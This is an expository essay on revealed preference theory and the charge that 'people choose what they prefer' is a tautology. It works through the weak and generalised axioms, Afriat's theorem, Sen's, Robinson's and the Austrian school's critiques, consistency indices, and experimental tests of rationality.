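# Are Preferences Patterns of Choice? Revealed Preference and the Tautology Objection

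## What does it mean to say that a preference is a pattern of choice?

Revealed preference theory is a tradition in economics that bases the theory of choice on observable choices, not on feelings, desires or what people say about them. The economist Paul Samuelson began it in 1938 with *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. In its strongest form, the theory includes the claim that to prefer soup to salad is just to choose soup over salad in a consistent pattern, and that "prefer" refers to nothing further in the chooser's mind. This claim is behaviourism about preference. The philosopher Beck (2024) reports in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that many economists endorse it and that most philosophers of economics have tended to reject it. Part of the dispute is over whether the word "prefer" adds anything if the claim is true. If preferring is choosing, then "she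 chose the soup because she preferred it" seems to mean no more than "she chose the soup".

### Menus, orderings and the weak axiom

A preference is a comparison between two options, such as preferring soup to salad. An ordering ranks all the options from best to worst. It covers every pair and contains no cycles, so if soup ranks above salad and salad above pie, soup ranks above pie. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. A menu is the set of options open to someone on a given occasion, and her choice is the option she takes from it.

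Suppose a customer chooses soup from {soup, salad}, soup from {soup, pie} and salad from {salad, pie}. The ordering soup, salad, pie fits all three choices, and so does a utility function that assigns 3 to soup, 2 to salad and 1 to pie. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would work equally well, because only their order matters here. The ordering also predicts that she will choose soup from {soup, salad, pie}, a menu she has not yet faced.

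If she instead takes salad when all three are on offer, no ordering fits, because she has chosen each of soup and salad when she could have had the other. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules this out. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state it in a form that allows for ties. Suppose a and b are both on menu A and on menu B. If a is among the options she would choose from A, and b is among those she would choose from B, then a must also be among those she would choose from B. For a chooser who always settles on a single option, this means that whatever she takes from a large menu, she must also take from any smaller menu that still contains it.

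If we know her choice from every possible menu, Rubinstein and Salant note, those choices fit an ordering exactly when they satisfy the axiom. Anyone who always takes the top-ranked option satisfies it. To see the converse, suppose her choices from pairs ran in a circle: soup over salad, salad over pie, pie over soup. Whatever she took from the full menu, she would choose another dish over it when offered only those two, which violates the axiom. So a chooser who satisfies the axiom has no circles, and a ranking of every pair without circles is an ordering. The axiom is fairly demanding even with three dishes. There are 24 ways to pick one dish from each of the four menus that contain two or three of them, and only six satisfy the axiom, one for each possible ordering.

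A violation can also make a person's choice depend on how the options are offered. Take the customer who picks salad from the full menu but soup from {soup, salad}. If the waiter offers her everything at once, she has salad. If he first asks whether she wants pie, then offers soup or salad when she says no, she has soup.

Economists call a set of choices rationalisable when some utility function of a stated kind would have produced it. Real records cover only a few menus, so economists rely on the generalised axiom of revealed preference and a theorem, proved by Sydney Afriat in 1967, that shows how to build a utility function from a finite set of purchases.

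### What Samuelson wanted

By the 1930s economists had mostly stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction. Following Vilfredo Pareto, and then John Hicks and Roy Allen, they kept only the consumer's ranking of bundles of goods, which does not require knowing how much more she likes one than another. Samuelson thought this did not go far enough. He wrote that the discrediting of utility as a psychological concept had removed its one merit as an explanation of behaviour "in other than a circular sense", and that the newest theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". If economists could not learn by introspection how utility behaves, he saw no reason for them to claim introspective knowledge of the rates at which a consumer would trade one good for another.

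His remedy was to start from demand, meaning what people buy at given prices and incomes. In a market, the menu is everything the buyer can afford. The weak axiom then requires that if she buys bundle a when she could have afforded bundle b, she will not buy b at any prices and income at which she can afford a. From conditions of this kind, Samuelson recovered most of what the ordinal theory implied about demand, without mentioning utility. The exception was the implication that, once the buyer is compensated for the price change, the effect of the price of tea on purchases of coffee must equal the effect of the price of coffee on purchases of tea. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger axiom delivers this as well, which made the two theories equivalent in what they imply about demand. The programme had set out to do away with utility, but as Beck tells the history, it ended up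 supplying tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

Scholars disagree about whether Samuelson was ever a behaviourist. In 1938 he said that he could not see the missing implication as an important problem, "particularly if we are willing to dispense with the utility concept". Beck points out that in 1950 he declared that he had always wanted a theory with the same full empirical implications as the ordinal one, on better foundations. Historians call the puzzle of whether he changed his mind "Das Paul Samuelson Problem", and Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, examined it using Samuelson's archives. Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, presents Samuelson as an operationalist, someone who wants every scientific concept tied to a measurement procedure, and says that he redefined utility as revealed preference for this reason.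 Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed the work of the Harvard years from 1936 to 1940 and found that Samuelson tried contrasting approaches at first and advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. On that account, it is misleading to picture the young Samuelson as a behaviourist trying to rid economics of utility.

The 1938 paper appeared in February, so its more radical sentences are consistent with Moscati's dates. Cohen's reading is also closer to Moscati's than it looks, because an economist can insist on measuring preference through choice and still think that preference is more than choice.

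### Three claims under one name

That last point is a reason to distinguish the different uses of the phrase "revealed preference theory". Hands describes it as a broad framework with several quite different versions, and Beck separates three uses of the name.

The research programme is a set of methods. Economists usually know what people chose from some menus and want to forecast what they will choose from others. They take a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, fit the parameters to the known choices, and calculate which option on each new menu has the highest utility. Beck quotes this description from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The procedure is the lunch example on a larger scale, and it involves no view about what a preference is.

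The claim about evidence, which Beck calls the "epistemological thesis", is that economists should test their theories only against choices. This rules out questionnaires, brain scans and most of experimental psychology as evidence. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, see no principled reason for the restriction, since the range of usable evidence in other sciences keeps growing. But they allow that one could coherently adopt it to distinguish economics from psychology.

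The "ontological thesis", which concerns what preferences are, is that a preference ordering in economics is only a concise description of a pattern in choices. Beck states it as a claim about the economist's technical term, not the everyday word. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her own mind, as long as she keeps that meaning separate from the technical one. A more ambitious behaviourist would extend the claim to preferences in general.

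Dietrich and List show that even if choices are the only evidence of preferences, it does not follow that preferences are patterns of choice. Archaeologists use pots and broken tools as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could admit only choices as evidence and still hold that her theory is about something in the chooser's head. The word "revealed" even suggests this, because behaviour that reveals a preference is evidence of something other than itself. So the question of whether preferences are patterns of choice concerns only the ontological thesis. If that thesis turned out to be false, economists could still fit models to choices and forecast from them as before.

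### Choices made and choices one would make

The thesis is still ambiguous. A "pattern of choice" might be the choices someone has actually made, or it might be her choice dispositions, meaning what she would choose in given kinds of situation, whether or not they ever arise.

Actual choices can be observed, but there are too few of them to define a full preference ordering. Ten dishes make 1,013 different menus of two or more, and no one chooses from every menu, let alone before her tastes change. If preferences were patterns of actual choices, someone who had never faced a choice between soup and pie would have no preference between them. A record of past lunches would also imply nothing about tomorrow's, and economists want an ordering mostly for forecasting.

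Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma that shows a worse problem. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. Suppose an economist observes her only on ordinary days. Her record is then the same as that of someone who would drink coffee even before a meeting. If preferences are patterns in actual choices, the two people have the same preferences. Yet they would choose different drinks before the next important meeting, so an economist who gave them the same utility function would mispredict what one of them chose.

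This is why nearly all present-day defenders talk about what people *would* choose. According to Beck's summary, the philosopher Christopher Clarke thinks that someone prefers X to Y if she would choose X in some circumstances where Y is available. The formal theory also includes hypothetical choices, since Rubinstein and Salant define a choice function as covering any choice situation the individual might face.

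Treating preferences as dispositions to choose gives up part of the original idea's appeal, which was that it stayed with what economists can observe. A disposition can't be observed directly; a choice is evidence of one, much as a shattered glass is evidence that the glass was fragile. The behaviourist can answer that a fact about what someone would do is still a fact about behaviour, and that an economist can often check it by offering her the menu. That seems reasonable, though it leaves open what about the person makes her disposed to choose as she does. Guala (2019) argues in *Preferences* that economists' preferences are dispositions that depend on belief and could have many different underlying causes, and he concludes that they are neither behavioural nor mental. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, keeps the behavioural reading and concedes only a limited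 role for mental states, chiefly the chooser's beliefs about her options. The behaviourist position worth arguing about is therefore that a preference is just a disposition to choose, with no commitment about what underlies it.

### Mindless economics and its rival

The boldest modern statement of the behaviourist outlook is "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Dietrich and List find three claims in it:

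- Only evidence about people's choices should count in testing an economic theory.
- The content of an economic theory consists entirely of what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.
- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally by treating the agent as maximising some objective function, such as a utility function.

The claim about content ties preference most closely to choice. Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of risk aversion. They argue that no physiological examination could establish how risk-averse someone is, in the economist's sense, because only her choices reveal it. They add that if a theory draws on psychological or other evidence, either it makes new predictions about choice, which choices can test, or the addition is "vacuous". Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes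 them as writing that in the standard approach the terms "utility maximization" and "choice" are "synonymous", and that x is better than y for someone if and only if, "given the opportunity, the individual would choose x over y". The word "would" puts them among those who understand preferences as dispositions to choose.

Schipper thinks the second formula applies too widely. If a sealed black box takes x from the menu {x, y}, the formula implies that x is better for whatever is inside. But if the box turned out to contain a machine, Schipper says, most economists would find it absurd to credit the machine with welfare. Their reluctance cannot come from its choices, since a machine can copy any pattern of choices a person makes from a finite set of options. However, his objection is to a definition of welfare, which a behaviourist could give up while keeping the definition of preference.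 Gul and Pesendorfer deny that mental states belong in economics, but they do not say that people lack minds. Dietrich and List expect the two to talk about mental states like anyone else when they are not doing economics.

According to the rival view, mentalism, a preference is a real mental state that helps cause choices. Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot directly see but accept as real because their best theories require them. For a mentalist, the customer's ranking of soup, salad and pie describes, in a simplified way, a mental state she was in before she reached the counter. Together with her beliefs about what was in the bowls, that state led her to take the soup.

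It can be hard to see what behaviourists and mentalists disagree about when people choose what they want. Dietrich and List grant that if someone's choice dispositions are perfectly consistent and no risk is involved, exactly one ordering fits them, and it adds no information to them. The disagreement is clearer in a case from Rubinstein and Salant. A man has a clear sense of what he wants but, through some fault in his make-up, always takes the option he wants least. His choices always satisfy the weak axiom, and an economist could write down a utility function that predicts every one of them. The behaviourist has to say that he prefers what he takes, while the mentalist can say that he prefers the opposite and that something goes wrong between his preferring and his choosing.

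## What does the tautology objection say?

If behaviourism about preference is right, everyone who chooses consistently is choosing what they prefer, even the man who always takes the option he wants least. Critics reply that "people choose what they prefer" is then a tautology, a sentence that is true just because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried". They think we learn nothing about people from a sentence like that.

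### An old complaint

The objection is older than revealed preference theory. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) points out that one can define a person's interests so that he furthers them whatever he does, and that Joseph Butler argued against this move in sermons published in 1726. In economics, Irving Fisher wrote that "each individual acts as he desires". Alan Sweezy objected in 1934 that this meant only that "each individual acts as he acts", unless it was a testable claim in psychology. Murray Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, reports the exchange and adds that Samuelson took Sweezy's side. Samuelson, who founded revealed preference theory, had therefore endorsed the objection long before Sen used it against that theory.

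The most quoted version of the objection comes from the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962) she called utility "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Utility is the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and the evidence for this quality is that people want to buy them. She repeated the argument in a later textbook. Naked Capitalism's *Joan Robinson's "Introduction to Modern Economics"* (2014) quotes the textbook's definition of "metaphysical" language, which conveys no facts, describes no logical relations and gives no precise instructions, "and yet is calculated to affect conduct". The last clause mattered to Robinson because she thought neoclassical economists were unconsciously trying to make profits look as respectable as wages.

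Robinson's charge of circularity holds only if purchases are the sole evidence of utility and nothing follows from utility except those same purchases. Nobody objects when a doctor infers an infection from a rash and then explains the rash by the infection, because an infection has other effects the doctor can check, such as a fever.

Sen objected to revealed preference theory, and in particular to its use to show that people are selfish. If you choose x and reject y, the theorist says that you have revealed a preference for x, and then defines your utility as a set of numbers that represents your preferences. Under these definitions, you can hardly avoid maximising your own utility unless you are inconsistent. A single-minded egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility in what Sen calls an "enchanted world of definitions". He also complains that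 a theory that explains behaviour by preferences, and defines preferences only by behaviour, is "remarkably mute". Nuno Martins notes that Sen quotes the economist Ian Little as a supporter of the approach, which tries to explain behaviour without referring to anything outside it. Rothbard reports that Little was proud that the maximising individual "at last disappears" in his analysis.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) had already argued that the revealed preference approach assumes too little, because there are ways to find out what people prefer besides watching them choose, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* also attributes to him the view that it is an open question whether someone's behaviour reveals her state of mind,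 since she may be acting to hide it.

The economist Timur Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, turned this into a dilemma. He wrote that the claim that actions reveal preferences has two possible meanings, and is a truism on one and false on the other. If someone joins a riot against the government, it is a truism that she would rather riot than not. It does not follow that she wants a change of government, because she may have joined only because she thought it dangerous to stay out. Olaf Müller (2004) describes a similar choice for economic theory between being empirically empty and empirically false.

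### Three charges

These critics make at least three different charges, often in the same breath. The definitional charge is about what the word "prefer" means:

1. "She prefers soup to salad" means that she chooses soup over salad.
2. So "people choose what they prefer" means that people choose what they choose.
3. Nobody learns anything about behaviour from a sentence like that.
4. So nobody learns anything about behaviour from revealed preference theory.

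The unfalsifiability charge is about evidence:

1. Whatever someone does, an economist can find a preference that fits it.
2. If so, no behaviour could count against the claim that people act on their preferences.
3. If no behaviour could count against a claim, it is not an empirical claim about behaviour.
4. So "people act on their preferences" is not an empirical claim about behaviour.

The self-explanation charge is about the word "because" in "she chose the soup because she preferred it":

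1. Nothing explains itself.
2. If a preference is a choice, then her preferring the soup and her choosing it are the same fact.
3. So her preferring the soup does not explain her choosing it.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, calls this last argument the "no self-explanation objection". She distinguishes it from the complaint that revealed preference theory gives no *causal* explanations, and answers both by disputing the account of explanation they assume.

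One charge can hold where another fails. Suppose someone believes that people always do what gives them the most pleasure, and that pleasure is a feeling. Asked about a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, he answers that the soldier must have felt a flash of pleasure in doing it. His claim is not true by definition, because the feeling and the act are different things. Nor is it a self-explanation, because such a feeling, if the soldier had it, could explain what he did. But the unfalsifiability charge holds, because the believer will never let any act count against his claim.

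The explanation "she had soup on Monday because she had soup every day that week" is open to the self-explanation charge but not the unfalsifiability charge. We could falsify it by finding that she had pie on Thursday. It still fails because having soup every day that week includes having soup on Monday, which is the fact to be explained.

A sentence can be true by definition and also state a real explanation. "Sunburn comes from the sun" is true because of what "sunburn" means, but the sun still explains why someone's shoulders are red.

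Sen distinguished between the charges. Right after calling the theory mute, he granted that Samuelson was "undoubtedly right" to deny that the theory was meaningless in a technical sense. His reason was that it requires people's choices to be consistent, and observation might show that they are not. He added that this requirement has "surprising cutting power", but doubted whether anyone could test it well outside the laboratory. If you polled economists of different schools, he wrote, some would call the theory unfalsifiable, some falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some "patently false".

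### True by definition, but useful

The definitional charge goes wrong in its last step. Suppose "vegetarian" means someone who eats no meat. Then "Vegetarians eat no meat" is true by definition, and a cook would learn nothing from it. But "Anna is a vegetarian" could be false, and a cook who hears it knows what to leave out of dinner tonight and tomorrow. The definition settles what the claim about Anna means, but whether it is true depends on what she eats.

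The word "prefers" can work in the same way. Suppose an economist sees a customer take soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie. She could still choose from the three possible pairs of dishes in eight ways. If the economist claims that she is choosing by an ordering, he must expect her to take soup from both pairs that contain it, which rules out six of the eight. If he adds that she ranks salad above pie, he rules out one more and has predicted her choice from every pair. If she then takes salad from {soup, salad}, he was wrong. These predictions follow from the claim that her choices have a certain pattern, not from the definition of "prefers" or the one choice he saw.

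Behaviourists about preference identify preferences with *patterns* of choice, and a single choice is not a pattern. If "she prefers soup" reported only her choice at that one lunch, it would add nothing to the fact that she chose soup then, and the critics would be right.

A critic could answer that the word "prefers" still adds nothing to the pattern. The behaviourist agrees, because on this view a preference is the pattern. "Vegetarian" likewise adds nothing to the facts about what Anna eats and would eat, but it is a convenient word for them. The critic may still doubt that a pattern can explain the choices that belong to it. This is the self-explanation charge again, and it needs a separate answer. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that a disposition to choose can sometimes explain a choice, and under some conditions explains it better than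 a psychological state would.

The definitional charge is partly right, as Sen's discussion of selfishness shows. A definition is harmless as long as people stick to it. But an economist might defend "everyone maximises their own utility" as true by definition, then conclude that everyone is out for themselves. The meaning of "utility" has then changed from a set of numbers that represents choices to personal advantage. Sen calls this use of the approach "a robust piece of evasion". Someone could make the same slip with Kuran's riot by moving from "she would rather riot than not" to "she wants the government to fall".

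Kuran's dilemma leaves out one reading. "She would rather riot than not" could be a claim about her choice dispositions, meaning that she would riot in conditions like today's. That is not a truism, because she may have rioted on a whim and might well stay at home if the same conditions recurred. It also implies nothing about her politics. Suppose one rioter hates the government and another fears what the crowd does to people who stay away. Both riot today, but if they both knew that staying at home was safe, only the one who hates the government would riot. The behaviourist can describe the difference between them by what each would choose, though what each believes about the danger matters here.

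### Which choices make up the pattern?

How well the reply works depends on whether the pattern consists of actual choices or of dispositions to choose.

Suppose a preference is a pattern in the choices someone has made so far. "She prefers soup to salad" then means that she has taken soup whenever she could have had either. This tells us more than that she took soup on Monday, because it also covers her other past lunches and could be false of them. So the charge that it is true by definition fails even on this reading. But past lunches imply nothing about the next one, so any forecast depends entirely on the further assumption that she will go on as before.

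One could also count her future choices, so that the pattern covers every lunch of her life. The claim would then bear on next Monday, but only because next Monday's lunch would be part of what "prefers" means. Her preference today would also depend on what she eats in thirty years.

Defining preferences as dispositions to choose works better than defining them as actual choices, since a claim about a disposition covers more than the lunches someone actually eats. But the claim covers other days only if the disposition lasts, and someone who would choose soup today may be tired of it by Friday. Sen saw that this makes testing difficult, because when time passes between two choices, it is hard to tell an inconsistent person from one whose tastes have changed. People also like variety. Someone who alternates between soup and salad may have a steady preference for alternating, in which case,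 Sen says, the sequence of lunches should be studied rather than each lunch alone.

So the reply to the definitional charge succeeds if preferences are dispositions, provided the economist also assumes that these dispositions are stable for a while. Without that assumption, a preference is informative only about the moment when someone has it.

### Preferences that last as long as the act

Some economists, members of the Austrian school, reject the assumption of stability and accept the consequences. The school tries to deduce economics from the fact that people act to achieve ends. Ludwig von Mises, its leading figure in the twentieth century, granted in *Human Action* (1949) that deduction yields only tautologies, but he did not think this was a defect. He observed that the axioms of geometry already imply Pythagoras's theorem, yet nobody denies that we learn something from the theorem.

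Rothbard called this idea "demonstrated preference" and credited Mises with the clearest account of it. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, we can deduce that he preferred the concert. If he spends five dollars on a shirt, he preferred the shirt to anything else he could have done with the money.

Sweezy objected that it is circular to explain actions by desires when we can discover the desires only through the actions. Rothbard replied that we already know action in general has a motive, because that is what distinguishes it from the movements of stones and planets. We then look at what a man did to find out which motive he had. The general claim does not depend on this inference, he argued, so there is no circle. He also rejected the demand that economic laws be open to refutation, which he thought economists had borrowed from physics. Physicists have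 to guess at their laws and test them, whereas economists, he claimed, already know that their axioms are true.

This is a reasonable defence of the general claim. "People act for ends" does mean more than "people act as they act", since it distinguishes buying a shirt from sneezing. And an Austrian need not accept the premise that "prefers" *means* "chooses". *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference*, a Mises Institute column defending Rothbard, says that choice reveals the chooser's highest preference, but that this "isn't a claim about the meaning of 'preference'".

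The defence is much weaker for particular preferences. Pythagoras's theorem lets us work out the third side of a right-angled triangle from the other two, but we cannot work out any of a man's other choices from the fact that he preferred the concert to the film tonight. Rothbard himself insists that an action reveals part of a man's ranking at the time he acts, and that there is "no warrant" for assuming that the ranking stays the same afterwards. Changing one's mind is not irrational, and he accuses Samuelson of confusing consistency, which rules out circular rankings, with constancy, which rules out changes of mind.

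The Mises Institute column goes further. It does not assume that preferences from different choices are consistent with each other, or that someone who now faces A and B has any view about menus with other options. If the lunch customer takes soup over salad on Monday, salad over pie on Tuesday and pie over soup on Wednesday, the Austrian records three preferences, each of which existed when she acted, and has no expectation about Thursday. Likewise, if a prude would like a ban on pornography but cannot get one, the column excludes his wish, because demonstrated preference covers only the choices he actually faces.

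No observation could contradict this view, and it doesn't help predict what anyone will choose next. Rothbard accepted these limits because he wanted demonstrated preference as a foundation for deductions about utility and welfare. Other economists did not. He quotes Charles Kennedy, who asked in what respectable science anyone would accept "for one moment" the assumption that preferences stay constant, but who kept the assumption because he thought utility theory would have no use without it. Rothbard called this giving up truth for "a spurious usefulness". But an economist can treat constancy as a hypothesis instead of an axiom. She can suppose that the customer's ranking will last the week, use it to predict Friday's lunch, and check the prediction on Friday.

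## Could any set of choices prove the theory wrong?

Some sets of purchases at known prices fit no preference ranking, if we assume that the buyer always wants more and that her ranking stays the same throughout. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 lets us check this mathematically. The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable starts from the premise that an economist can find a preference to fit whatever someone does, which is false under these assumptions.

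### Two shoppers and a theorem

Suppose a shop sells only bread and cheese, and let (1,2) stand for one loaf and two cheeses. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2. A customer buys (1,2) for 5, although (2,1) would have cost her 4. On Tuesday a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1, and she buys (2,1) for 5, although (1,2) would have cost her 4.

If she always likes having more, no ranking fits both purchases. On Monday she could have bought (2,1) and spent the remaining 1 on a third loaf. She chose (1,2) over the resulting (3,1), which she likes more than (2,1), so she must rank (1,2) above (2,1). On Tuesday she could have bought (1,2) and a third cheese, but she chose (2,1), so by the same reasoning she must also rank (2,1) above (1,2).

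To state the general rule, number the purchases. Let pᵢ be the list of prices at purchase i, xᵢ the bundle she bought then, and pᵢ·xⱼ what the bundle xⱼ would have cost at those prices. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define two relations between bundles:

- xᵢ R xⱼ, or "xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ", if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ. She could have afforded xⱼ when she bought xᵢ.
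- xᵢ P xⱼ, or "xᵢ is strictly revealed preferred to xⱼ", if pᵢ·xᵢ > pᵢ·xⱼ. She could have afforded xⱼ and had money left over.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids any cycle with a strict step, so no purchases may satisfy both x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁. Our customer violates it with a cycle of two, since x₁ P x₂ and x₂ P x₁. The weak axiom compares bundles only in pairs, whereas the generalised axiom also rules out longer cycles. The generalised axiom is more lenient about ties, because it allows cycles without a strict step.

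Afriat proved that three statements are equivalent for any finite set of purchases:

- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- There are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each per purchase, such that uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for every pair of purchases.
- Some well-behaved utility function rationalises the purchases, meaning that each bundle she bought has at least as much utility as anything else she could have afforded.

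"Well-behaved" here means strictly increasing (more of any good adds utility), continuous (utility never jumps) and concave (roughly, each extra loaf adds no more than the one before).

A well-behaved function requires the axiom because it must give xᵢ at least as much utility as xⱼ if xᵢ R xⱼ, and more if xᵢ P xⱼ. A cycle with a strict step would therefore give x₁ more utility than itself. Surprisingly, the converse also holds. Whenever there is no such cycle, the numbers uᵢ and λᵢ exist, and they define a utility function in which the utility of any bundle x is the smallest of the values uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ).

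We can apply the recipe to a second customer, who faces the same prices as the first. She buys (3,1) on Monday and (1,3) on Tuesday, spending 5 each time. Each bundle would have cost 7 on the other day, so neither purchase reveals a preference for one bundle over the other, and she passes. We can set both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1. The utility of b loaves and c cheeses is then the smaller of b + 2c − 5 and 2b + c − 5. Both of her purchases have a utility of 0, and no bundle she could have afforded on either day has a higher one.

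For the first customer, the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible for two positive numbers. So we know, without trying any functions, that no well-behaved function fits her purchases.

A behaviourist about preference thinks that a preference is a kind of pattern in a person's choices. He would say that the first customer's purchases lack such a pattern, rather than that she is acting against her preferences.

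### Assumptions behind the test

The assumption that she wants more is essential. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number rationalises any purchases, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. So the claim that people maximise *some* utility function is indeed unfalsifiable if we place no restriction on the function.

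The claim becomes testable under the mild assumption that, for any bundle, there is a slightly different one that the buyer would like better. If a ranking of that kind fits her purchases, Afriat's theorem implies that a continuous, concave utility function fits them too. A finite set of purchases can therefore count against the textbook theory as a whole, but never against continuity or concavity in particular.

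### How far from consistent?

The generalised axiom is an all-or-nothing test, and one inconsistent purchase among a hundred is enough to fail it. According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024), sufficiently rich data will rarely pass exactly. Economists therefore measure how far a set of purchases is from passing, most often with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index.

Suppose another bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than e times what the buyer spent on that occasion, where e is between 0 and 1. The index is the largest e that leaves no violations. The first customer spent 5 each day, and the bundle she passed over cost 4. At e = 0.8, her reduced budget is 4, so each bundle is only just affordable when she buys the other. There is then no strict step and no violation. Any larger e leaves a strict cycle, so her index is 0.8. The second customer's index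 is 1.

An index of 0.8 means that some well-behaved utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as anything that cost at most 80 percent of what she spent on it. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes an index based on how much money a trader could make from someone's inconsistency. A trader could buy (1,2) at Tuesday's prices and (2,1) at Monday's, paying 4 for each, and sell each bundle to the first customer for the 5 she originally paid. The trader would gain 2 of the 10 the customer spends.

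These measures could revive the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because everyone gets some score and an economist who accepts a low enough one will never find a violation. The claim that people approximately maximise utility can fail only if the economist says in advance how close counts as approximate. We also need to know what score someone would get without maximising anything.

### When a pass means nothing

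Suppose prices stay the same while a shopper's income rises every month, and she always spends all of it. Each month's budget line, which shows the bundles that cost exactly her income, lies wholly outside the previous one, so she could not have afforded any of her later bundles in earlier months. Her later purchases can be revealed preferred to her earlier ones, but not the reverse, so no cycle can form. She passes the test whatever she buys, so passing is no evidence that she has a preference ordering. A violation is possible only when budget lines cross.

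Even when the lines cross, the test may be weak. Monday's and Tuesday's lines cross at one and two-thirds of each food, if the shop sells fractions. Suppose a third customer picks a point at random along each line, with every point equally likely. Her Monday purchase has a one-in-three chance of being one she could also have afforded on Tuesday, and her Tuesday purchase has the same chance of being one she could have afforded on Monday. She violates the axiom only if both happen, so a shopper with no preferences would fail this test one time in nine and pass it the other eight.

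Stephen Bronars proposed this kind of comparison in 1987, measuring a test's power by the share of simulated random choosers who violate the axiom. Tests with more crossing budget lines are more powerful because there are more ways for choices to conflict. For example, 22 purchases contain 231 pairs that might conflict, as well as longer cycles.

Gary Becker made a related point about random shoppers in "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962). A shopper who picks at random along her budget line spends, on average, half her money on each food. With a budget of 5, that is 2.5 loaves when a loaf costs 1 and 1.25 when it costs 2. A large crowd of such shoppers buys less bread when its price rises, as the law of demand predicts. So when a market obeys the law of demand, we can't conclude that anyone in it maximises anything. The generalised axiom can detect random choice, but only if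 economists apply it to each person's purchases separately and the budget lines cross often enough.

Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford proposed a single score that combines a test's result with its difficulty in "How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?" (2011). They give a shopper 1 for passing and 0 for failing, then subtract the share of all possible purchases that would have passed. In the two-day example that share is eight-ninths, so the second customer scores only one-ninth for passing and the first scores minus eight-ninths for failing. When Beatty and Crawford applied the score to records of Spanish households, nearly all of the households passed, but this was weak evidence for the theory because almost any purchases at the prices and incomes they faced would have passed too.

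### What people do

Experimenters can choose budget lines that cross many times. The test needs only prices and purchases, so they can run it on any chooser, including a language model. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts along a budget line that the computer drew at random. A point in one account usually cost more than a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account, each equally likely, and paid the participant for the points put in that account in that round.

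The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent to remove a typical participant's violations. Older participants scored about five percentage points lower than younger ones. Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. This suggests that the index carries some information about how people behave outside the experiment.

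A participant can get a perfect score without choosing sensibly. Someone who always puts every point in the first account has an index of 1, because she maximises a utility function that counts only those points. Yet when the second account offers more points, she ends up with fewer points for the same chance of being paid. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's data, with the two accounts swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, the choices of someone who cared only about amounts and odds should be consistent across the original and mirrored data combined. The average index fell to 0.733. Assuming that people care only about amounts and odds gave the choices more ways to conflict with the theory.

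Chen and colleagues compared experimental choices with ordinary shopping. They recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and gave them 22 choices of the same kind, with 11 possible splits on each line. Only 28.2 percent made no violations, although the average index was 0.941. When the researchers simulated people who chose at random, just 1.5 percent scored above 0.9. A high score was therefore hard to get by luck, and most of these customers came fairly close to passing the test.

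The exact theory, which claims that each customer maximised one well-behaved utility function in all 22 choices, was therefore false of about 72 percent of them. The approximate theory did much better. The exact theory's failures are a problem for the unfalsifiability charge, since no choices could count against an unfalsifiable theory.

Chen and colleagues also had two years of meat and vegetable purchases for the same customers. The average index for these purchases was 0.946, slightly higher than in the experiment, which makes the shoppers look just as consistent in the supermarket. In a further test, the researchers kept each person's monthly budgets but shuffled the shares she spent on meat and vegetables among the months 10,000 times. They counted her as an approximate maximiser if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled records scored higher than her real one. By this standard, 77 percent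 were approximate maximisers in the experiment but only 23 percent were in the supermarket. A shopper can therefore have a high index because her budgets make it easy to score well, even if she responds to prices little better than chance.

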